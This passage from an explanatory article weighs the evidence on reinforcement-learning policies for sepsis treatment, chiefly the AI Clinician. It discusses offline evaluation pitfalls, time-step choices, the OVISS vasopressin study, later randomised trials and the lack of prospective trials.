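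They built their own version with one-hour steps, using 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended neither treatment during long stretches of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues object that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one chosen example proves little. They are right that the example is not conclusive evidence about the AI Clinician. But Gottesman and colleagues also found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated the rarely tried alternative more highly. Ignoring rare transitions, as the AI Clinician does, should reduce this problem.

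Komorowski and colleagues concede that four-hour steps are coarse and call them a compromise with the available data. Shorter steps would also make evaluation harder. With hourly steps, 72 hours contain 72 decisions, and if the policy agreed with the doctors 90% of the time at each one, it would match every decision for only about five in 10,000 patients. The real number would be higher, because doctors often leave a dose unchanged for hours. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) examines the choice of step length.

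The developers also checked their model with a simulation. When simulated patients received the doctors' usual treatments, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% in reality. The match is good, but it tests the model only on the doctors' policy, and the claimed benefit comes from departing from that policy.

### From records to trials

Both sides agreed that the AI Clinician was not ready to treat patients. Komorowski and colleagues called it a proof of concept that needed testing in clinical trials. Three of them had co-written both of Gottesman's papers.

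The OVISS study of 2025 examined a narrower question: when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, to norepinephrine. This requires far fewer choices than setting two doses every four hours, so the treatment more patients received should match the learned rule. The rule recommended vasopressin earlier and more often than doctors used it. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, reports that the study covered more than 14,000 patients and projected lower odds of death under the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). By a standard calculation, a hidden factor could fully explain that result if it was linked to both the treatment and death by a risk ratio of about 1.46, which is not a strong link. The title of CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* therefore overstates the finding.

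In November 2026 a randomised trial found that starting vasopressin earlier did not improve mortality or other outcomes, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026). The trial was probably VASSPR, which a University of Aberdeen listing describes as comparing a lower and a higher threshold for adding the drug. ClinicalTrialsFind's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants. If 40% of patients die under the usual approach, an odds ratio of 0.81 would reduce that to 35%, and a trial of this size would detect the difference only about two times in three. The trial also tested a fixed threshold, not a rule that adapts to each patient. Its result therefore weakens the general case for earlier vasopressin but does not refute the learned rule.

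The AI Clinician's preference for less fluid and more vasopressor has also been tested indirectly. In the ARISE FLUIDS trial, patients who received less fluid and earlier vasopressors did not spend more days alive and out of hospital, according to the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal's summary. Those patients were in emergency departments, and again everyone in a group followed the same strategy.

Much of the newer research still relies on past records. Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, report that their policy scored higher than the doctors on three estimators, by 9.18 to 8.60, 18.42 to 17.76 and 17.80 to 17.50. The records show how the doctors' patients fared, yet the estimates for the doctors differ by a factor of two. Unless the estimators use different scales, this gap is much larger than the claimed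 improvement. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) applies offline value estimates to policies based on language models.

*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids off-policy estimates by running the learned policies on simulated patients and measuring SOFA scores and lactate. The training data come from a policy that acted in the same simulator, so good results there don't show that a method works when the data come from real doctors, who chose treatments partly for reasons that weren't recorded.

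No randomised trial appears to have tested whether a learned dosing policy improves survival from sepsis. This gap is common in medical AI. *Transforming sepsis management* cites evaluations in which prospective trials supported fewer than 10% of the AI devices approved by the US regulator. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2* lists a prospective study of the AI Clinician running in real time as not yet recruiting. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* gives a planned total of 64 participants, including the intensive-care doctors who will evaluate the system. That is enough to find out whether doctors consider its advice dangerous, but far too few to measure an effect on mortality.

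A trial would also have to measure what doctors do with the advice, because the estimates above assume that they always follow it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) sorts critical care physicians' choices into plans that the AI mentioned, neighbouring doses and everything else. If doctors often choose a neighbouring dose, the policy patients receive is a mixture of the doctors' judgement and the program's advice, and it needs its own evaluation.
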